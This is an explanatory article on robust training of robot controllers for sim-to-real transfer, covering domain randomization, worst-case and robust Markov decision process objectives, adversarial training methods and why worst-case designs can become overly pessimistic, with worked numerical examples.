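# Worst-Case and Distributional Robustness in Moving Learned Controllers from Simulation to Reality

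## Why does a controller trained in simulation need to be made robust?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers train in simulation because it is fast, cheap and harmless. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) taught a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, which a 100-core cluster produced in roughly eight hours. At 0.04 seconds a step, one real arm would have needed about 46 days of nonstop pushing. Simulation is even more useful for legged robots, because they fall while learning and any fall can break something.

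No simulator is exactly right. The robot maker Figure taught its humanoid robots to walk entirely in simulation, and *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, its account of the work, states that such training guarantees success only on the simulated robots. Robust training tries to address this problem by preparing the controller for many possible versions of the physics instead of one best guess. Its variants differ mainly in how much weight they give to unlikely but damaging cases.

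### Policy, return and simulator parameter

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does, and here it is usually a neural network. For example, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, worked with the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Their galloping policy took in the tilt of the body, how fast the tilt was changing and the eight motor angles, and it output a desired position for each leg 150 to 200 times a second.

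Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's network by trial and error to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run, or episode. At each step, the Minitaur received a reward equal to the distance it had moved forward, minus a small penalty for energy use. An episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the robot tipped too far.

The simulator parameter ξ is the list of numbers that fix one simulator's physics, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, the expected return is

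J(π, ξ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and E averages over chance, such as the starting position. J depends on two things, so a policy has no single score: it has one for every ξ. The nominal simulator is the one that uses the designer's best estimate, ξ₀.

### Where simulators and machines differ

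*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that the phrase "sim-to-real gap" covers. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and the "performance gap" is the difference between a policy's returns in the two. A large error in the simulated physics can leave the policy's returns unchanged if the task does not depend on the quantity that is wrong. Muratore and colleagues give the example of an idealized rolling ball, whose mass has no effect on its motion, while the length of a pendulum matters a great deal to a controller that has to balance it.

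Friction is a frequent source of error. Muratore and colleagues note that it is hard to model and that simulators often underestimate it, so a policy may learn motor commands too weak to move the real robot at all. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur robot apart and weighed its parts, but they still had to estimate each part's inertia (its resistance to being turned) by assuming that the part had uniform density. Errors in such values can make a robot overshoot or undershoot.

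Motors cause at least as much trouble. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) calls their dynamics a dominant source of modeling error. A simulated motor typically delivers whatever torque the policy commands, but in a real motor, torque levels off as the current rises. Before Tan and colleagues added this effect to their simulator, the real Minitaur often sank down or failed to lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. Torque also falls with battery voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages, but simulators rarely include batteries. *Physical AI* (2026) still lists saturation, limited motor bandwidth and dead zones (ranges of small commands that produce no motion) among the mismatches that humanoid robots face.

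Delay is a less obvious difference between simulation and reality. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, so the action seems to take effect at once. A real robot keeps moving while the network computes, so the action responds to a measurement that is already out of date. On the Minitaur, the lag was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the learned controller, compared with zero in the original simulator. A lag this long can make a feedback rule that is stable with instant measurements start to oscillate, because it keeps correcting errors that have since changed.

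Most simulators also treat contact with the ground as rigid, though real surfaces and feet always give a little. In two-legged robots, even small errors in contact stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change the ground forces and step timing, and so cause a working policy to fail, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025).

Simulator errors are likely to hurt a policy more often than they help it, because a search for the highest simulated return favors any behavior that those errors happen to reward, including behavior that is impossible on the real machine. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure of this effect called the simulation optimization bias, which compares a policy's return in the simulators used for training with its expected return in others from the same distribution. The bias is always optimistic, and on average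 it shrinks as the number of training simulators grows. A single measurement can still be better in reality than in simulation. The Minitaur, for example, trotted at about 0.50 meters per second in simulation and 0.60 in reality.

A controller trained in simulation can fail completely on the real robot. With the original simulator, training produced only a slow walk for the Minitaur, and the real robot fell over immediately. After Tan and colleagues added a better motor model and the measured delays, training produced a gallop of 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. Peng and colleagues trained a network for the arm in one fixed simulator. It succeeded in about half of the test episodes when they varied the simulated physics, and in none of ten trials on the real arm.

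Improving the simulator is the first thing to try, and the Minitaur results support this, since random shoves during training did not rescue controllers that had learned in the poor simulator. But measurement cannot remove all of a simulator's error. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) describes mass-produced robot arms that all differ slightly, and a single arm whose dynamics change as it ages. A perfect model of one arm would still be wrong for the next arm, or for the same arm a year later. The designer therefore has a set of plausible parameter values, Ξ, and has to decide what it means for one policy to do well across it.

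### Three objectives

The simplest choice is to ignore the set and train for the best estimate:

maximize over π: J(π, ξ₀)

This is the right objective if ξ₀ is right. It gives no weight to what happens anywhere else.

Domain randomization instead maximizes the average return over simulators drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Calling that reference distribution p₀, the objective is

maximize over π: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p₀

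The training program draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, usually keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and updates the policy on the results. Redrawing ξ at every step can produce motion with no physical cause. In a review, Muratore and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes whose sizes change while their positions stay fixed, so that the cubes lose contact or run into each other. The review traces the roots of randomization to the Monte Carlo method of the 1940s, which computes results by repeated random sampling. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and motors during learning and achieved what the review calls arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics.

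Designers choose the distribution, and their choices differ widely. Peng and colleagues did little calibration and randomized 95 parameters over broad ranges, with the mass of each arm segment varying from a quarter to four times its default value. Tan and colleagues had measured their robot, so they varied its mass by only 20 percent either way. They varied inertia, which they had only estimated, by 50 percent, and the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds.

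Randomization made a large difference on the real arm. The type of network that had failed all ten trials without it now succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials. A network with memory, which can infer the physics from what has just happened, succeeded in 89 percent of 28. These samples are small, but the improvement from zero to 67 percent is unlikely to be luck. Figure also trains with thousands of simulated humanoids that each have their own physical parameters, and it shows ten real robots walking on one unmodified network. These results don't establish whether training for the average over random draws protects enough against the rare bad case.

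Worst-case robustness drops the average:

maximize over π: the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in Ξ

The formula selects the policy whose lowest return across the simulators in Ξ is highest. Tanabe and colleagues use this objective with ξ fixed during each episode. It needs no probabilities, which is useful when they are unknown, but this also means that an implausible simulator counts as much as a likely one once the designer includes it in Ξ. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, judge that the resulting caution helps when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

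A fourth objective, distributional robustness, is to maximize the expected return under the worst member of a chosen family of probability distributions over simulators, usually distributions close to p₀.

Researchers often describe the minimization as the move of an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the physics after seeing the policy. Some training methods implement this opponent as a second learning program. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, distinguish this adversary from the one in research on attacks against a robot's sensors. A sensor attack falsifies what the policy observes but leaves the physics unchanged. When the physics are uncertain, the policy observes the true state, but its action has a worse result than expected.

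A defense against false sensor readings may not help when the physics differ from the simulation. A common defense against false readings is to make the policy smooth, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the action. A robot with a smooth policy can still slip on a wet floor, because the policy chooses each step before the foot starts to slide. We consider only robustness to different physics here. Ordinary sensor noise and delay are part of the sim-to-real gap, and a designer can include them in ξ, but deliberate deception is a separate subject.

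### A running example

Suppose a legged robot has to cross a floor, and Ξ contains three simulators. The robot's feet grip well in the typical simulator, less well in the slippery one, and hardly at all in the extreme one, where the motors also respond late. The reference distribution p₀ gives these simulators probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, respectively. The available policies are fast, balanced and cautious. All the numbers are invented to show how the objectives differ.

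| Policy | Typical (0.70) | Slippery (0.25) | Extreme (0.05) | Average over p₀ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −100 | **80** | −100 |
| Balanced | 85 | 75 | 20 | 79.25 | 20 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Take the typical simulator as the nominal one. Training for it alone selects the fast policy, with a return of 100. The averages are:

- Fast: 0.70 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × (−100) = 70 + 15 − 5 = 80
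- Balanced: 0.70 × 85 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.05 × 20 = 59.5 + 18.75 + 1 = 79.25
- Cautious: 50, since its return is the same everywhere

Domain randomization therefore also selects the fast policy, whose average return is higher by 0.75 points. The policy's disastrous return of −100 in the extreme simulator lowers its average by only 5 points, because that simulator has a probability of 0.05.

The worst-case objective depends only on the last column, so it selects the cautious policy, which scores 50 there while the other two score 20 and −100. The cautious policy scores 35 points less than the balanced policy in the typical simulator and 25 less in the slippery one, but 30 more in a simulator that has probability 1 in 20 under p₀.

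The cautious policy also shows why minimizing the performance gap is a poor goal by itself. Its return is 50 in all three simulators, so its performance gap is zero whichever one matches the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing that gap. Taken literally, a policy that returned 10 everywhere would meet this aim just as well.

None of the three objectives selects the balanced policy, even though its average return is within 0.75 of the best and its return in the extreme simulator is 120 points higher than the fast policy's.

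## How is a controller trained against a worst-case adversary?

### From Wald to H-infinity control

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case objective between 1939 and 1950 as the maximin rule, a general way to make decisions without probabilities. His rule already had the form of a game in which the adversary moves second, knowing the decision.

Control engineers applied the same game to moving machines. H-infinity control, which dates from the 1980s, treats whatever the model leaves out as a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. It limits the error z that the disturbance can cause, such as drift from a planned path. A controller achieves the level g if, starting from rest,

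Σ|z|² ≤ g² Σ|w|² for every disturbance w

where the sums run over time. With g = 2, a disturbance with a total energy of 1 causes an error energy of at most 4, whatever its timing and direction. In the game behind this bound, the controller acts to make Σ(|z|² − g²|w|²) small while an opponent chooses w to make it large. The second term charges the opponent for the energy it uses, so pushing harder does not automatically pay.

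Model errors fit this scheme because a wrong parameter acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pushing back at its feet. Engineers can solve the game for linear systems, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes exact solutions as infeasible for most nonlinear ones. In 2005, Morimoto and Doya had proposed that the controller and a "disturber" learn together by trial and error instead.

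### Robust Markov decision processes

A second line of work began with errors in estimated probabilities. A Markov decision process describes a system that, at each step, is in some state s. The controller takes an action a, and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The best expected return from each state, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a: Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

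The sum runs over the possible next states. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. This works because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains. With γ = 0.9, fifty passes leave at most about half a percent of the original error.

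The trouble is that P usually comes from limited data. Satia and Lave studied worst-case planning for uncertain P in 1973, but the modern theory comes from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In the report version of the first, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaced the single distribution P(· | s, a) with a set U(s, a) of distributions and let an adversary pick from it:

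V(s) = max over a: min over p in U(s, a): Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

This is the robust Bellman equation. The extra minimum can change which action the controller chooses. For example, suppose a robot can make a long or a short stride. A successful long stride leads to a state worth 10, a successful short stride leads to a state worth 8, and a fall is worth 0, ignoring discounting and immediate rewards. The designer estimates that a long stride causes a fall with probability 0.1, but anything from 0.1 to 0.4 is plausible. For the short stride, the estimate is 0 and the plausible range is 0 to 0.05. Under the ordinary equation, the long stride is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the short stride 8, so the robot makes the long stride. The robust equation uses the worst plausible probabilities, which makes the long stride worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the short stride 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so the robot makes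 the short stride.

Value iteration still converges with the minimum. If one guess for V exceeds another by at most d in every state, each possible average on the right-hand side is larger by at most γd, so the smallest average is also larger by at most γd.

### Why rectangularity matters

The robust equation gives the true worst-case return only if the adversary may choose anew, and independently, at every state and action, an assumption Iyengar calls rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the uncertainty set as a Cartesian product, with a separate set of options for each state. A choice in one state then never restricts the choice in another, just as the x-coordinate of a point in a rectangle does not restrict its y-coordinate.

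This independence makes dynamic programming possible. The adversary has to minimize the current reward plus all the rewards that follow. If its current choice leaves all later options open, the adversary can solve the later problem first, store the answer as V(s′), and then solve the current problem separately. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the adversary's move as a local optimization problem at one state and action. Without rectangularity, the stored values may be wrong because the worst physics for one state may be incompatible with the worst physics for the next.

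Two versions are common. In the (s, a)-rectangular version, which the equation above uses, the adversary has a separate set of possible transitions for every action. In the weaker s-rectangular version, it picks the transitions for all actions in a state together, before the policy selects an action. The best policy may then have to choose its actions partly at random, so that the adversary can't target a single action.

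Friction breaks the assumption, since a single coefficient affects every step. In the floor-crossing example, suppose that the first half of the floor is level and the second half is a ramp, and that the cautious policy shuffles without lifting its feet. Grip slows the shuffle on the level half but helps on the ramp. The total return of 50 might then divide as follows:

| Simulator | Level half | Ramp | Total |
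|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Slippery | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Extreme | 30 | 20 | 50 |

An adversary that must keep one simulator for the whole crossing can't lower the return below 50. A rectangular adversary can switch simulators partway, so it uses the typical one on the level half and the extreme one on the ramp. This lowers the return to 40, which is lower than any single simulator in Ξ gives.

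This loss comes from letting the level floor and the ramp have different physics, not from letting the physics change over time. Iyengar proved that if a policy is stationary, meaning that it has no memory and treats a state the same way on every visit, an adversary that must choose once for each state and action does exactly as much damage as one that chooses again at every visit.

A policy with memory can have a higher worst-case return than any stationary policy. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and an unknown but fixed setting determines which is which. The best stationary policy chooses at random every time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, sees which state it reaches, and chooses correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state, the worst-case return is about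 2.37 for the stationary policy and 4.29 for the policy with memory. The network with memory that Peng and colleagues ran on their robot arm may have benefited from the same effect. A robust Bellman equation cannot capture the benefit of learning the physics in this way, because its adversary can change them at the next step.

Dropping rectangularity, however, makes the problem harder to compute. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The proof builds the Hamiltonian cycle problem into the adversary's task. Only one state gives a reward, so the adversary tries to keep the system away from it for as long as possible, and it can achieve the longest delay only if the network of states contains a loop that passes through every state exactly once.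 *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that value iteration relies on the shrinking-error property, which has no counterpart for non-rectangular sets.

Sources differ slightly on who deserves credit for the idea. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) cites both 2005 papers for the result that convergence and optimal stationary policies require rectangularity. In his report, Iyengar complains that an early version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work wrote down a robust recursion without proving that it gives the robust value or recognizing that rectangularity was needed. He also credits them with first showing that the adversary's local problem is easy to solve for sets built from statistical confidence regions.

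With such sets, robust planning takes moderately more computation. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, robust and ordinary value iteration both took about 150 passes, but the robust version took a little under twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long. In small problems about when to stop a process, planning for a 95 percent confidence set reduced the return under the estimated probabilities by about 15 percent, but raised the worst-case return to more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy.

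Robots have far more than 2,000 states. The simulated HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner common in research, needs 17 numbers to describe its position and motion. Dividing each into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states. Even where the theory guarantees fast convergence, a single robust Bellman update can require too much computation to be practical, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Researchers therefore turned to neural networks for both the controller and the adversary.

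### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues took the H-infinity view that modeling errors act like forces and trained a network to apply those forces. They argue that nobody can list every way a simulator might be wrong, so their adversary pushes on body parts that the designer selects, up to a maximum strength, rather than working from a list of parameters. It can push on the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah, the foot in the one-legged Hopper, and both feet in the two-legged Walker2d.

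At every time step both networks receive the current state. The controller outputs motor commands, the adversary outputs forces, and the simulator computes the next state from the two together. The controller receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Set the weights of both networks at random.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run episodes with both networks acting, and update the controller to raise the return.
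3. Freeze the controller. Run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the return.
4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Each network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The updates used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

The main setting is the maximum force the adversary can apply. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues liken raising the maximum to concentrating on a smaller and worse fraction of cases, but they warn that very large forces make learning unstable. A strong enough adversary can also make the task impossible, which leaves no successful behavior to reward.

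The trained adversaries chose sensible forces for each situation. When a cart stood still with its pole leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay underneath. The Hopper's adversary held the robot back while it was in the air and partly lifted it while it was on the ground, which reduced the friction under its foot.

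The tests covered five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs per task and method because results varied so much with the random starting weights. The comparison method was TRPO without an adversary. With no disturbance at test time, the best policies from each method scored as follows:

| Task | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
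| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

Adversarial training raised the best score by 7 percent in HalfCheetah and 8 percent in Walker2d, and made almost no difference elsewhere. Its advantage was larger when Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the torso or pendulum and the friction with the ground after training. The ordinary policies then lost much more of their return than the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained policies also did better when new adversaries were trained against the finished policies, though this test favors them because it resembles their training.

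The mass and friction results are more interesting because training never varied either quantity. They support the idea that training against forces also helps a controller handle errors in parameters. But the experiments included no controller trained with random pushes or randomized physics, so they don't establish that the pushes had to come from an adversary. All the experiments were also in simulation.

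### Three kinds of adversary

"Worst case" can mean quite different things depending on what the adversary controls and how often it may change its mind.

| Adversary | What it chooses | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Pushes on selected body parts, up to a limit | Every step | Pinto and colleagues |
| Transition | Probabilities of the next states | Every step | Iyengar |
| Parameter | One ξ, such as a mass or a friction coefficient | Once per episode | Tanabe and colleagues |

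The force adversary is a good model of wind, collisions and people bumping into the robot. It can time a push for the moment a foot leaves the ground, whereas a constant error in mass is the same at every moment. However, a push on the feet is a poor model of motor delay, the second problem in the running example's extreme simulator. A controller may withstand every permitted push and still start to oscillate when its commands arrive 20 milliseconds late.

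The transition adversary is the most flexible of the three if its sets are wide, and it fits the mathematics best. How well it models a real machine depends on how quickly conditions change. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, with data networks, where a message can return long before conditions shift. By this reasoning, the transition adversary suits a floor with wet patches better than an arm of unknown mass.

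The parameter adversary fits that arm, whose mass may be anywhere in a range but stays the same throughout the episode. Tanabe and colleagues built their method for this case and compared it with M3DDPG, an earlier algorithm that they adapted so the adversary could change the parameter at each step. When both methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, theirs had the better worst-case return on 17 of 19 simulated tasks. They attribute the difference to excessive caution in M3DDPG, which trains against a stronger adversary than the test contains.

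### What a solved max-min problem guarantees

Write z* for the best achievable worst-case return and π* for a policy that achieves it. Then

J(π*, ξ) ≥ z* for every ξ in Ξ

and no other policy can promise more over the same set. In the running example z* is 50. If the real robot matches one of the three simulators, the cautious policy has an expected return of at least 50 on it.

The guarantee holds only if some ξ in Ξ reproduces the real robot. If every simulator in the set has rigid feet and the real feet are soft, we can't infer anything about the real robot from z*. The guarantee also applies only to an average over random outcomes, so a single run can still end in a fall.

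Grand-Clément shows that when the designer builds the set from data, the real return reaches z* with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. If the set contains the true model for 95 percent of possible data samples, the guarantee holds for at least 95 percent of them. This requires no assumption about which models in the set are likely.

Any policy's guaranteed return is its worst-case return over the set of simulators. If training fails to find the best policy, the guarantee is lower than it could have been but still true. However, the reported guarantee is too high if the search misses the worst simulator for that policy. Neural network adversaries can miss it because gradient descent can stop at a simulator that is worse than its neighbors but not the worst in the set.

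### Why alternating training may miss the solution

If the controller and the adversary take turns responding to each other, they can cycle without solving the game, even with only three policies and three simulators. Suppose play starts in the typical simulator, where the fast policy is best. The adversary switches to the extreme simulator, and the controller responds with the cautious policy. That policy's return is 50 in all three simulators, so they are equally good choices for the adversary. If it chooses the typical one, the controller switches back to the fast policy and the cycle repeats.

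Turn-taking can also move away from the solution. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two numbers, of which one case is

f(x, y) = y² − x² + 4xy

The controller sets x to make f large, and the adversary sets y to make f small. The solution is x = y = 0. For a given y the controller's best reply is x = 2y, and for a given x the adversary's best reply is y = −2x. Starting from y = 1, the replies are x = 2, y = −4, x = −8, y = 16, and they keep growing in size without limit. If both sides instead take small gradient steps at the same time, they spiral in to zero if the step size is below 0.2. Pinto and colleagues' method gives each side a limited number of updates per turn instead of computing complete best replies, which reduces the risk of such divergence but does not remove it.

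Training against a single worst simulator may also fail to keep the controller at a good policy. For example, a controller might have to balance poles of different masses, where tuning it for heavy poles makes it drop light ones and vice versa. The best compromise performs equally badly on the heaviest and lightest poles. If the adversary selects only the heaviest pole, the next updates tune the controller for heavy poles and move it away from the compromise. The adversary then switches to the lightest pole, and the updates tune the controller for light ones.

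M2TD3, a method by Tanabe and colleagues, addresses both problems. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) predicts the policy's return. Here the critic receives the simulator parameter as well as the state and action, so it can estimate how the return would change if, say, the mass were larger. A gradient step then adjusts the actor to raise the predicted return, while another adjusts the parameter to lower it. M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst parameter, five in the main version. It trains the policy against whichever is currently worst and updates only that candidate. If a candidate comes too close to another or is hardly ever the worst, M2TD3 gives it a new random value.

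Keeping several candidates seems to help. On a pendulum task with unknown pole mass, the average worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were around 100, so the improvement from five to ten could be due to chance.

Tanabe and colleagues also tested a version of Pinto and colleagues' alternating method in which the adversary chooses parameters instead of forces. On all 19 tasks, it had a lower worst-case return than simultaneous training with the same underlying algorithm. However, the alternating version's critic did not receive the parameter, so alternation may not explain the whole difference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes another fix, which treats the controller as a leader whose updates account for the adversary's response and adjusts the adversary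 so that training gets harder gradually. This method outperformed the comparison methods on both tasks tested.

Better training dynamics still do not guarantee a solution to the max-min problem. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin (822 against 318 on the pendulum). Domain randomization had the higher worst-case return on the other six, although it does not optimize for the worst case. On a HalfCheetah task with a narrow parameter range, it scored about 6,760 in the worst tested simulator, while M2TD3 scored about 5,270. A policy that solved the max-min problem would have scored at least as high as domain randomization, unless the tests missed a much worse simulator between the ten parameter values they tried.

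## Why can a worst-case adversary be too pessimistic?

In the running example, the worst-case objective selects the cautious policy, although the balanced one does much better in the likely simulators. Researchers often call such controllers too pessimistic or too conservative, but the complaint can have four causes. The objective does not account for how unlikely the worst simulator is. The uncertainty set may contain tasks that no policy can solve. The adversary may change the physics mid-episode in ways that no real machine would. A strong adversary may also prevent the controller from learning at all, which is a failure of training, not of the objective.

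### Ignoring how likely the worst case is

The cautious policy would remain the worst-case choice even if the extreme simulator had a probability of one in a million. If we vary that probability and keep the other two simulators in their original proportion, the cautious policy has a higher average return than the fast policy only when the probability is above about 21 percent. It has a higher average return than the balanced policy only when the probability is above about 52 percent.

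Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, show how small the region of failure can be. If the uncertainty set is a box centered on the nominal parameter values, with one axis per parameter, classical robustness analysis enlarges the box until it touches the first point where the system fails. Lagoa and Barmish compare the failing regions to icicles, thin slivers that reach toward the center but fill very little of the volume. The tip of a single sliver then limits the size of the box, even if nearly everything around it is safe. They report that this shape is common, especially with many uncertain parameters.

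Their main example concerns stability, which means that a system settles down after a disturbance. A linear system is stable if every root of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. The nominal polynomial here is

(s + 1)¹² (s² + 0.002s + 1)

Two of the polynomial's roots lie at about −0.001 ± i, just inside the stable region. Each of the 12 lowest-order coefficients may be off by up to r in either direction. Kharitonov's theorem, which covers every combination of these errors by checking only four polynomials, guarantees stability for r below 0.021.

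Lagoa and Barmish then set r to 0.03, about 40 percent above this limit, and drew 100,000 sets of errors uniformly from the larger box. The estimated probability of stability was 0.99951, so about 49 draws were unstable. Yet the box that the theorem certifies fills only about 1.4 percent (0.7¹²) of the larger box's volume.

A short calculation explains the gap. Call the errors in the coefficients of 1, s, s² and so on q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. Small errors shift the real part of the two delicate roots by about

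(q₂ − q₄ + q₆ − q₈ + q₁₀ − q₁₂) / 128

The system becomes unstable if this shift exceeds 0.001, which happens when the sum in parentheses exceeds 0.128. The sum's largest possible value is 6r, which reaches 0.128 when r is about 0.021, the limit the theorem gives. With r = 0.03 the sum can reach 0.18, but only if all six errors are at their limits with the right signs. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the probability that their sum exceeds 0.128 is about 0.0006, close to the simulated figure.

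Lagoa and Barmish also found the same pattern in a least-squares problem with 15 uncertain entries, where a fixed solution had to keep its error below a limit. It did so for every combination of entries up to a radius of about 0.0112. At a radius of 0.018, about 60 percent larger, the risk of exceeding the limit was still only about 0.0001. Lagoa and Barmish's 1997 paper *The uniform distribution* reports that systems can often go far beyond classical robustness limits with a surprisingly small risk of instability.

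A serious argument for the worst case is that nobody knows the true probabilities, and that 0.99951 depends on an assumed distribution. Lagoa and Barmish themselves give the example of a mass on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its average response to a slowly varying force is about 2.31 if all stiffness values are equally likely and 2.00 if they cluster tightly around the middle.

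Dependence between the errors can matter even more. Suppose a single hidden cause changes the polynomial's six critical coefficients together, by equal amounts and with the harmful pattern of signs. If the common amount is uniformly distributed between −0.03 and 0.03, the formula above gives a probability of instability of about 14 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for independent errors. A robot can have errors of this kind if, for example, an engineer weighs all its parts on the same faulty scale.

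The objection shows that a low estimated risk is not a guarantee. But anyone who raises it also accepts that the size of the risk matters, since otherwise they would have no reason to argue about the distribution. Not knowing the probabilities is a reason to consider several plausible distributions, not to treat the worst point in the box as if it were certain.

Another reply is that designers want caution when a single failure is intolerable. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that knowing a self-driving car typically avoids crashes would do little to reassure passengers and regulators. They would be more convinced by evidence that its designers made it act conservatively even in unlikely situations. Rigter accepts that such a car may be slower or less versatile, and elsewhere criticizes the worst-case approach for worsening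 performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one.

In the running example, suppose a fall is so serious that the fast policy's return in the extreme simulator should be −10,000 instead of −100. Its average then drops from 80 to −415, and domain randomization selects the balanced policy, which still returns 20 in that simulator. The need to avoid falls therefore rules out the fast policy, but it gives no reason to prefer the cautious policy to the balanced one. The worst-case objective is easier to justify if the designer accepts no falls at any probability, because domain randomization would select the fast policy again if the extreme simulator were improbable enough.

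### Tasks that no policy can solve

Suppose the running example also includes a fourth simulator, a frictionless floor where every robot that tries to walk falls and gets −100, and a new policy that stands still and gets 0 everywhere. In the original three simulators, standing still loses to the cautious policy, whose worst case is 50. With the frictionless floor included, every walking policy has a worst case of −100 or below, so the worst-case objective selects standing still. If standing still were not available and no return fell below −100, the three original policies would tie.

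*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a household robot. An adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The robot has to decide whether to look for the bowl without knowing where it is, and it is penalized if it tries and fails. In normal use the bowl would always be in an unlocked cabinet, so the robot should always try. But the worst-case solution is never to try, because the adversary can hide the bowl in the locked cabinet.

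The same problem appeared in tests on Lava World, a small grid surrounded by lava. The controller has to find a goal it cannot see, and it loses 1 point at each step until it gets there. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is in that square. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. If the adversary puts the goal in the lava, a controller that keeps searching the safe squares loses 20 points, so it does better to jump into the lava immediately. The controller trained against a worst-case adversary learned to jump immediately, so it also failed when the goal was on safe ground.

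Domain randomization produced the same behavior in Lava World, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. Impossible tasks can therefore spoil training for the average too, but only if they are common or carry very large penalties, whereas one impossible simulator is enough to spoil training for the worst case. If the frictionless floor had a probability of 0.01 in the running example, the fast policy's average would fall only from 80 to about 78, and domain randomization would still select it.

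One could reasonably blame the uncertainty set rather than the worst-case objective, which was applied as the designer specified. On this view, the designer should not have included a frictionless floor. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) partly supports this view. It lists the difficulty of constructing uncertainty sets, which can make them too large, as one reason for overly pessimistic policies.

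For simple tasks, a better set may be easy to find. In one example from Lanier and colleagues, a cart balances a pole against random pushes, and a designer can adjust the maximum force by hand until the task is hard but possible. They contrast this with a warehouse robot whose simulator can vary the building's layout, the objects and the traffic. An adversary could put an item out of reach or block an important hallway forever, and writing rules against every such case may be impractical. A smaller set may also omit conditions that the robot will meet.

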